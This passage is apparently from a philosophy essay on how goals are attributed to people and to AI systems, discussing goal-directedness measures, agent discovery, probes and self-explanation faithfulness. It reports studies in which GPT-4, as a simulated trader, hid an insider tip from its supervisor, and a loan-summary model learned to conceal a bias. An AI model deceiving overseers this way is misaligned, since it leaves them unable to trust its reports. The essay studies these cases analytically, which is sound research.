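When Löhrer explains a woman's walk to a café by the value of meeting her friends, he means the value she sees in meeting them. Bedau means actual benefit, which doesn't depend on what she sees as good. Her kidneys benefit her without her thinking about them, while a smoker may see something good in a cigarette that only harms her. If the woman's friends have called off the meeting without her knowing, she still walks to the café in order to meet them, although the trip benefits nobody.

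Bedau can include the disappointed woman because she believed that the trip would be worthwhile. But his condition can then be met in two different ways. Either the behaviour benefits something, as with kidneys, or somebody believes or intends that it will be of value, as with the woman. A person who wanted only to do harm, and saw nothing good in it for anyone, might not meet the condition at all. The two alternatives also need separate arguments. Even if the example of the marble in the bowl shows that kidneys must be good for something to have a goal, it gives no reason to think that people act for whichever of their goals they value most.

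## Attributing goals to artificial agents

People ask what an AI system was trying to do in the same words they use about one another. In an experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an investment manager in a simulated firm. GPT-4 is a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It received an insider tip, traded on it, and left the tip out when it reported the trade to its supervisor, although nobody had told it to lie. Most people would say that it left out the tip to deceive the supervisor.

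Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, doubts that the experiment shows this. A machine could toss one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit it. A quarter of the time it would announce a trade and a cover-up, but the cover-up's effect on other people would play no part in producing that announcement. GPT-4 is far more complex than this machine, but its role and aims came from the prompt, so it may only have been continuing a story about a crooked trader.

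Shkolnikov suggests comparing a system that falsely denies having traded, which protects its gains, with one that falsely claims to have traded, which gains it nothing. If a model favours the false report only when it benefits, that is evidence that the benefit of misleading someone helps explain its answer. Sehon similarly asks whether he would have blushed even if blushing had done him no good. In tests on two families of openly available models, Shkolnikov found some behaviour that looked deceptive but involved no such mechanism. In other tests, however, what the recipient knew affected how strongly a model favoured a misleading answer.

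### Looking at behaviour and looking inside

Behavioural methods infer a system's goal from what it does, while mechanistic methods look for the goal among its internal states. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) links mechanistic methods to Davidson's idea that a state inside the agent causes the action. It links behavioural methods to Dennett's intentional stance, which we take when a system is too complicated to predict from its physics or its design. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires to the extent that we can predict what it does by treating it as if it had them.

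Davidson belongs on both sides of this division. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein group him with Dennett as philosophers who think we attribute beliefs and desires to explain behaviour.

### A measure based on prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They measure how well we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a certain goal, compared with guessing at random. Suppose a mouse sees cheese either to its left or to its right, and heads towards it 80% of the time. We can calculate how goal-directed the mouse is with respect to the cheese in four steps:

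1. Give each outcome a value, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every level of success a mouse could have, find the most random behaviour that would produce it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does.
3. Choose the pattern of behaviour that best predicts the actual mouse, and average the logarithm of the probability it gives to each of the mouse's moves.
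4. Subtract the result we would get by treating each move as a coin toss.

The best prediction is that the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, so the score is:

*(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19*

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The score is always 0 for an outcome the system can't affect.

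The measure resembles Sehon's first rule, to look for a goal that the behaviour suits. It has no counterpart to his second rule, about value, because any outcome can be the candidate goal. A marble that always rolls to the bottom of a bowl would score as high as the perfect mouse if we counted its direction as a decision. MacDermott and colleagues do not make these comparisons, which are inferences from their definition.

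They point out that the score depends heavily on which outcomes we measure. Any system that always does the same thing in the same circumstances can get the highest possible score with respect to its own actions. We would therefore learn little from the fact that a language model is highly goal-directed towards the text it writes. A low score may also mean only that we haven't thought of the right goal.

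### A test that changes the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It ends up in the square it chose 75% of the time, and otherwise slips into the other one. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with a probability of 0.3. Suppose we put the cheese on the left 90% of the time instead, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up in the square it didn't choose. Either change makes left the better choice. If the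 mouse has enough trials to discover this and switches to the left, we have good evidence that it had been going right to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues provide an algorithm that uses such experiments to identify a system's decisions and the outcomes those decisions are meant to bring about.

The definition is causal, but we can apply the test by changing the mouse's surroundings, without looking inside it. Löhrer makes a very similar claim about people, that someone who acts for a goal would have done something else if that had been the best way to reach it. The parallel is again an inference, since Kenton and colleagues take the idea of being moved by reasons from Dennett.

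Kenton and colleagues also apply the definition to a thermostat. If we changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But engineers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as one. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for most systems that learn by trial, error and reward, because these stop adapting once training ends. They conclude that much of the goal-directedness of simple agents comes from the process that creates them.

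That conclusion is awkward if we want to know what GPT-4 was trying to do rather than what its training selected for. But a language model can respond to new information within a conversation, even after its training is over. Goldstein and Levinstein use this to answer the objection that such models can't change their beliefs, and it may also help here. If we tell a model that a command now deletes files instead of saving them, and it stops using the command, it has adapted to a change in what its action does. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, it could then be an agent in its own right.

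### Whether there is a fact to find

Rajcic and Søgaard think that no method can measure goal-directedness objectively. They object to behavioural methods because a mouse's behaviour may not show whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can always add another detail to a goal, and the same behaviour may fit both versions. The methods also have a practical limit. If two mice compete for the cheese, what each should do depends on what it expects of the other, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

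Mechanistic methods face the problem that different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. A goal may also depend partly on the surroundings. A mouse might look for cheese by searching for something yellow, though nothing inside it represents cheese as such. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness captures only how well a system fits the model we are using to describe it.

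The experiment is weak evidence for this, since the program was given only the networks' fixed settings. Most mechanistic research examines a network's activity while it runs, which may reveal much more. The point about details is stronger, but it doesn't show that there are no facts about goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes someone who arrives at the office and says he left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, yet he clearly doesn't believe it is in his hand. Similarly, there may be no fact about which of two very similar goals a mouse has, though it is clearly after the cheese and not the exit.

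Rajcic and Søgaard also consider the reply that the measures are useful whether or not they are objective. They accept this if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions hold. A bolder reply is that a result can depend on our choices and still be objective. The measured length of a coastline depends on the length of the ruler, but once we have chosen a ruler, the coast determines the result.

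### Combining the two methods

Later work has tried to separate what a system aims at from what it can do. Tom Everitt and colleagues first tested language models' abilities, then measured how well each model used them to pursue a given goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests with a study of a model's internal states. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time.

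The model did worse in larger and more crowded mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key.

It is unclear whether the model was trying to get the key. It may have mistakenly represented a door, or it may have learned from descriptions of games that players pick up keys, and its behaviour in this maze fits either explanation. Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs for reading information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze with the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. In principle, a probe could also show whether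 the model represented a door that wasn't there.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that such a discovery would not be enough to show that a model *believed* there was a door. People sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, and acceptance depends more on the stakes than belief does. To tell the two apart, we have to see how the model behaves in different situations. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) starts from recent causal work on individual agents to examine when several agents count as one.

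### Why language models are harder to read than animals

Smith and colleagues describe belief, desire and action as a triad in which knowing any two usually lets us work out the third. We have a good idea of what animals desire, since most of what they do serves feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating. If a hungry dog ignores a bowl of food, we can infer that it hasn't noticed the food. We are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires of a language model, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

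The fact that training rewarded a language model for predicting text accurately does not show that the model wants to do so. Evolution rewarded animals for leaving descendants, yet few animals have that as a goal. A model's beliefs are also less stable than an animal's. If we describe a situation to a model to test its beliefs, it may take the description as true or as a cue to play a part. And a model that only converses does nothing except produce text, so we can't observe it acting against what it says. This is less of a problem for models that write programs or control other software.

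Even when behaviour clearly serves an end, a simple habit may explain it. Smith and colleagues imagine a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play. It may be trying to deceive its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. We could test this by checking whether it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical. They discuss a similar case in which a language model summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality, and it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. The model might be planning to conceal the bias, or it might just have learned a way of writing about some people.

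### Beliefs and desires in language models

The best evidence that language models represent things comes from a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could still read from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that when researchers altered that activity to represent a different board, the model chose moves that suited the altered board, so it was using the information. They add that later research found a collection of local rules, some of them conflicting, rather than a single consistent method.

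A representation of a board is a belief only if it combines with desires to guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for this suggestive but not decisive. Programming systems built on language models can divide a large task into steps, write and test code, and change the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such a system wants to fix a bug and believes the bug is in a certain file. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if such descriptions are useful, and perhaps indispensable, we have good evidence that the systems really are agents.

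If a system's goals come from its user, that is only a weak reason to deny that it has them. Sehon's Hayden shucked corn because his father told him to, and he still had a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability a more serious threat, because a small change in the wording of a request can produce very different behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with a single set of beliefs and desires. They suggest that each conversation may involve a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Alternatively, all the conversations may serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, but this suggestion needs independent support, since almost any answer could be an attempt to please someone.

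Millière and Buckner survey a wide range of views. Some philosophers think it is a mistake even to ask whether a language model has beliefs. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that we are right to say these models answer questions, and that nothing can answer a question without beliefs and intentions. Patrick Butlin takes a position in between. He counts a system as an agent if it learns to choose outputs because they help it reach a goal, but thinks it has desires only if it also reasons with its goals and acquires a coherent set of them through learning. Millière and Buckner think that many systems built on language models arguably count as agents in Butlin's sense, but that most don't have desires.

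Detecting beliefs directly in models has proved difficult. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. Friedman and Duede report that later probes have overcome many of these problems, but that there is still no agreement on whether the models have beliefs.

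### Testing the reason a model gives

We can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. But it explains the answer only afterward, so it may give plausible reasons that had no influence on the answer. Shkolnikov points out that if we ask a model to choose a number secretly and later ask which number it chose, a reply of "seven" doesn't show that it had chosen seven earlier.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested stated reasons by changing the facts they mention. A model read a question and a short profile of each possible answer, chose one, and said which other candidate it had ruled out and what that candidate's profile lacked. In one case the question was which of two films had the director who died later. The model said it had ruled out a third film, *The Hole in the Wall*, because the profile didn't mention the director's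 death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010 and asked again, the model chose *The Hole in the Wall*. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, the model kept its original answer.

Three fairly small models (7 to 8 billion parameters each) went through this procedure on 387 questions. In cases where only one of the two added sentences made the model choose the candidate it had rejected, that sentence was the missing fact 3.57 times as often as the irrelevant one (uncertainty range 1.54 to 8.26). The difference was not statistically significant for three other models, or for the original three when they had six candidates instead of four. Even an irrelevant sentence had more effect when added to the profile of the candidate the model had named than to the profile of one it hadn't mentioned.

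So the stated reasons seem to have had some connection with the choices, but the evidence is modest and hard to interpret, for reasons familiar from human action. A much better reason to reject *The Hole in the Wall* was that it wasn't one of the two films in the question. If the model had kept its answer after getting the missing fact, it might have done so for that better reason, just as the yogurt would have replaced the avocados as the reason in Capraru's example. Conversely, a flat hunter may reject a flat for its noise but say that it has no balcony. Adding a balcony might change her mind even though its absence wasn't why she said no.

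In an earlier trial, Rastogi found that about 32% of the specific reasons were false, because the profile contained the fact cited as missing. That alone doesn't show that they were invented afterwards. A model might reject a candidate because it has misread the profile, just as Erin left the room because she wrongly thought the meeting was over.

Larger models may explain their own answers more accurately. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models proposed changes to a text that were meant to reverse their own answers, and the changes worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations help a separate program predict the models' answers to related questions. But an explanation could help with prediction without being what led to the answer.

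*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a stricter test. Suppose a model judges that Jordan was generous to stay late and finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's judgement, its explanation should mention the secrecy.

### What would settle the matter

None of these experiments was meant to decide between Davidson and Sehon, so we have to infer what each side would accept as an answer. Davidson's challenge clearly applies, since a prompt may contain several good reasons for an answer and we want to know which one the model acted on. A causalist would look for an internal state that represents one of these reasons and alter it without altering the states that represent the others. If the answer changed to match, and not by some accidental route, she would have found the cause. The Othello experiment comes close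 to this for board positions. Rastogi changed the text rather than the model's internal states, so that experiment shows what the choice depended on but not which state produced it.

Sehon would start from behaviour, asking whether the system found new means when the old ones stopped working and whether the goal made sense given the rest of what it did. The tests proposed by Shkolnikov and by Kenton and colleagues provide this kind of evidence. An internal representation of a goal would not be enough for him, since someone can think of revenge while mowing the lawn for another reason. Löhrer would also have to ask which of the possible goals was most valuable from the system's point of view. But we don't know what, if anything, a language model values, so his rule is hardest to apply in the cases where we most need help identifying the goal.

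The two sides could still disagree even with all this evidence. Smith and colleagues imagine a huge table that stores a language model's replies to an exhaustive set of inputs. Over those inputs, the table would behave exactly like the model, including when we described changed circumstances to it. A causalist could deny that the table had any goal, because it would contain no state that combined a desire with a belief. Stout could deny it too, because no process in the table would be working out what to do. To agree with them, Sehon would need to appeal to something besides the table's behaviour. Actual language models are not such tables, because, as Millière and Buckner note, they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.
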